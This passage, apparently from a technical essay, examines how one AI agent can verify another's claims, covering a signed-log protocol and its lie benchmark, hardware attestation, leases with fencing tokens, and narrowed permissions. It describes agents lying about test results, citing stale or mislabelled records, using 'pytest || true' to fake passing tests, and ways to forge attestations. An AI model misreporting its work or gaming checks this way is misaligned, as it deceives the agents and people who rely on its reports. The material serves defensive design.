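2. An *executor*, a program that B doesn't control, runs the command and tells the signer whether it succeeded.
3. The signer adds the result to the log and marks it as the executor's.
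4. B writes its message and attaches the two records with their inclusion proofs. The signer signs the whole message.
5. A checks the signature and the proofs, using a public key that it already trusts, and then checks whether the records support the claim.

The claim is *proven* if the executor's record shows that this exact command succeeded. It is *unproven* if B attached no evidence, or if B ran the tests itself and only reported the result to the signer. It is *failed* if the evidence fails verification, the tests failed, or no record matches. A should reject a message with a failed claim but can treat an unproven claim as an ordinary self-report, since an honest agent may lack evidence.

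A genuine record of a successful command can still mislead. The command "pytest || true" reports success whether or not the tests pass, so PCM fails any claim that cites it. Other commands can succeed without running any tests when used with an option that skips them. PCM can't catch all of these, so A has to decide in advance which test commands it accepts.

PCM also covers claims that an agent reached a particular host, wrote a particular file or got a named person's approval. Approvals are hard to verify because agents name their own actions. B could name a harmless file-read request "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then cite her approval when asking for a refund. To prevent this, PCM requires linked records of the action, the question the signer asked Alice and her answer.

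### What the benchmark found

Ghosh generated 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file writes and human approvals. In 712 of them, the sender lied, for example by inventing an event, altering a record or reusing an old message. PCM accepted 10 of the lies (1.4%), marked 76 as unproven and rejected 626.

Ghosh also modelled what receivers could check under several existing protocols.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted (of 712) |
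|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| A signature on the sender's Agent Card | 712 |
| A signature on each message, with some protection against replays | 682 |
| Receipts showing that the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed authorisation for a payment (the AP2 protocol) | 504 |
| Message signature, log receipts and payment authorisation combined | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

Signatures helped little because an agent can sign its own lies. Log receipts exposed forged records, but they didn't stop an agent from citing a real record to support an unrelated claim.

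The design of the comparison favours PCM. Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the kinds of lie and modelled the rival protocols from their specifications, without running their software. Of the 712 lies, 450 were about tests, hosts or files, which a payment protocol was never meant to check. Ghosh also used the benchmark to improve PCM. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, and 13 of these exploited flaws that Ghosh then fixed. One flaw was that two programs could read the same network address differently, so an agent could "prove" that it had reached an address it never contacted. Lies that nobody has thought of yet may exploit similar flaws.

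PCM fully accepted 69 of the 83 honest messages, and it was about 59 times as likely to accept an honest message as a lie. That is well above the likelihood ratio of 11 that the migration required. But the ratio of 59 depends on the mix of lies in the benchmark, because PCM accepted every lie of one particular kind.

### Evidence that has gone stale

In all ten accepted lies, the sender cited a real event that later events had made out of date. In five, it cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, it cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. PCM correctly established that the event had happened, but the receiver needed to know whether the result still held.

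A can limit the risk by refusing old evidence. If the code changes at random about once an hour, the chance that it has changed since the test is about 8% after five minutes and 0.8% after 30 seconds. This calculation fails if B controls the timing, because B can run the tests, change the code and send its message within seconds. A does better if it knows when the code last changed and refuses any evidence from before then. If A has the file, it can compute its hash and compare it with the one in B's claim.

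Ghosh has designed two additions for a later version. One would make B attach every record made from the time of the test run until it sends the message, so that it couldn't leave out a later failure. This would add about 1 KB per record. The other would have the executor record which version of the code it tested, so that A could compare it with the version it is about to use.

### What hardware attestation proves

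PCM's records show what an agent did, while *hardware attestation* provides evidence of which program is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used this technique to show that a safety filter had checked an agent's answers. When the program containing the filter starts, the environment records the program's hash. The program then runs the agent and passes a hash of the question and answer to the environment, which signs it together with the program's hash. A user can check the signature, compare the program's hash with that of the published code, and confirm that the program produced the answer. The developer doesn't have to reveal the agent's instructions. In 210 trials,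 the researchers altered the filter, the signed document or the answer, and the check caught every change.

A valid attestation doesn't show that the answer is safe. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of the unsafe content in the test, and attestations for the content it missed would have been just as valid. A dishonest developer could also keep testing against the published filter until they found a way past it. The agents in this study used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the hardware measured the program that called the model but not the model.

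Even if the hardware did measure the model, A would learn only which model ran. A model that is wrong 40% of the time will be wrong just as often in a trusted environment. If B reads a database log that arrives late, its attested program will correctly process outdated information and report that writing has stopped.

A also needs to know what the measured program does. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an agent with secret code can prove that a particular program ran, but attestation alone can't show that the program deserves trust. An auditor could inspect the code privately and publish its findings with the code's hash. A could then compare that hash with the one in the attestation, but would have to trust the auditor.

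*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's behaviour as well. Its system, AEGIS, would certify that the agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it is allowed to do. This is closer to what a receiver wants to know, although an agent can stay within those limits and still do poor work.

### What attestation costs and how it can fail

Jin and colleagues found that running the agent and filter in the trusted environment increased response times by 25% to 38%. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The environment needed a larger server that cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, though the increase was only from about one cent an hour to about 19 cents.

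Protecting the model itself doesn't have to slow it much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found losses on the newer B200 chips of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and their figures leave out the time needed for attestation and starting the protected machine.

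Security is a greater concern than speed. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that someone with brief physical access to a server could make it treat old data as current and, on one type of Intel system, could forge attestations. The memory encryption keeps data secret but doesn't guarantee that it is up to date. The same month, *Mior* (2026) described a software-only attack on AMD systems that lets whoever controls the host machine forge attestations.

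An attestation can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection so that a client verifies a legitimate server but sends its data to a malicious one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

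Attestation is therefore weakest when the party that A distrusts also controls the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* discusses networks that let anyone contribute a server, and quotes security researchers who advise against "allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes". The same attestation is much stronger evidence if a cloud company that A trusts runs the server and B's owner can't get at the hardware.

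### Making a promise enforceable

None of these records can prove what B will do next. When B promises not to write during the migration, A can block B's writes or ensure that a late write has no effect, rather than rely on the promise.

A *lease* is a temporary right to use something, such as the right to write to the database for 30 seconds. B has to keep renewing its lease, so if B crashes, the lease expires and other agents don't have to wait forever. *LeaseGuard* (2026) enforces leases with a program that sits between agents and the resources they share. While a healthy agent holds a lease, the program blocks destructive actions by anyone else who lacks specific authorisation. It also blocks any operation it doesn't recognise.

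Expiry alone doesn't make a lease safe, because its former holder may not notice that it has expired. Checking the time just before each write doesn't solve this, since the write can be delayed on its way to the database. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

### When a paused agent wakes up

A *fencing token* closes this gap. Each time the lock service grants a lease to a new holder, it issues a higher number. The holder sends this number with every request, and the database refuses any request with a lower number than the highest it has seen. In the migration, this could work as follows:

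| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | B gets a 30-second lease with token 7 |
| 12:00:05 | B prepares a write, then pauses |
| 12:00:30 | B's lease expires |
| 12:00:31 | A gets a lease with token 8 and presents it to the old database |
| 12:00:32 | A begins copying the records |
| 12:00:50 | B wakes, still believes it holds the lock, and sends its write with token 7 |
| 12:00:50 | The database has already seen token 8, so it refuses the write |

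If A had asked B at 12:00:50 who held the lock, B would sincerely have given the wrong answer. The migration is safe because the database doesn't depend on what B believes.

A has to present its token before it copies anything. Otherwise, the database would still accept token 7, and B's write could arrive after A had copied that part of the data. A must also keep renewing its own lease until it has switched the users over.

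The database has to check the tokens on every write. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, the tokens help agents agree on who holds a lock, but the system doesn't check them on ordinary writes to storage, so an agent that wakes up late could still overwrite newer data.

A token also can't undo earlier actions. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) warns that a new token is no evidence that the previous holder's action never took effect. If B sent a payment just before its lease expired, A has to find out whether the payment went through before sending another.

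Language models make it harder to choose the length of a lease. In *Token Coherence* (2026), a system for sharing documents between agents, leases last 30 seconds by default, and the system can discard a good change because the model took too long to write it. If one answer in 20 takes more than 30 seconds and nothing renews the lease, the system will lose about one change in 20. The software around the agent could renew the lease automatically, but a stalled agent might then keep its lock indefinitely, just as a stalled server can keep sending heartbeats.

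### Narrower permissions and deposits

A can also rely less on B's promises by giving B fewer permissions. In PCM, a permission begins with a person's approval. Alice might let B request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. If she allows B to pass the permission on, B can give a subagent a limit of $100, but not $300. The receiver checks the whole chain of permissions, so it would reject a $500 request even if B's explanation was convincing. In the current version, Alice can't revoke the permission early, but no permission can last more than 24 hours.

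*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tested a similar system in 2,000 simulated cases of an attacker taking over a subagent. Without narrowed permissions, the subagent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. With them, it could perform 1.5 on average, exactly what its task required. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, and the simulation gave the unprotected subagent full access from the start. The result therefore confirms that the system enforced its limits, but not that people would set the right limits for real tasks. B could still misuse a permission it needs, for example by writing incorrect records.

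Where A can't block an action, it can ask B for a deposit. Mittal proposes deposits both for agents and for the evaluators who certify them, but hasn't tested the idea. The deposit needed to deter B depends on how often A can prove that B broke its promise. If B would gain 50 units by breaking it and A could prove one breach in four, the deposit must exceed 200. If a reliable log lets A prove every breach, anything above 50 is enough. But a deposit just above 50 would cover only a small part of A's loss if the migration destroyed data worth 1,000 units.

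Nor would a deposit have stopped the paused agent from writing, since B believed that it still held the lock.

### Objections to relying on records

All these methods require A to trust something new, such as a signer, a chip manufacturer or the program that enforces permissions. Anyone who steals the PCM signer's key can forge messages, permissions and log entries. But the signer is easier to secure than an agent, because it has a few fixed jobs and no language model that a malicious web page could mislead. Outside witnesses can countersign the log, which makes it harder for the signer to show different histories to different receivers.

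The objection is stronger when B's owner also runs the signer. PCM then protects A from an agent that is mistaken or under an attacker's control, but not from a dishonest owner. To guard against a dishonest owner, A needs a record from someone the owner doesn't control, such as the company that runs the database.

To answer a similar objection about evaluators who test agents and sign the results, Mittal proposes that they publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and that receivers compare the evaluators' predictions with what happens later. Mittal concedes that an evaluator could still profit from colluding with an agent before anyone noticed, and that repeating a test doesn't reveal whether the evaluator chose easy questions.

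It is also harder to prove from records that something didn't happen than that it did. When B says "I have stopped writing", it claims to have made no write since a certain moment. B can attach a record of its stop command and leave out a later write. A complete log would reveal the omission, but only if B has no unlogged route to the database. It is usually simpler for A to withdraw B's permission or use a fencing token, since A then doesn't have to prove that B has been idle.

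Providing evidence also takes time. A PCM receiver can verify a message in about a millisecond, but the sender first waits about a second for the signer to sign an up-to-date root. That delay hardly matters for an hour-long database migration. It is too long for a hazard warning, because a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 20 metres in that second.

Finally, many useful reports are judgements that leave no record. A log can show that B opened all 240 proofs in a collection, but not that it understood them. In OverclaimBench, even agents that covered every file missed many of the planted defects. A can ask B to separate what it did from what it concluded, and then check the actions against the log. A still needs another way to judge whether B is competent to draw those conclusions, such as hiding a few known errors among the proofs and counting how many B finds.
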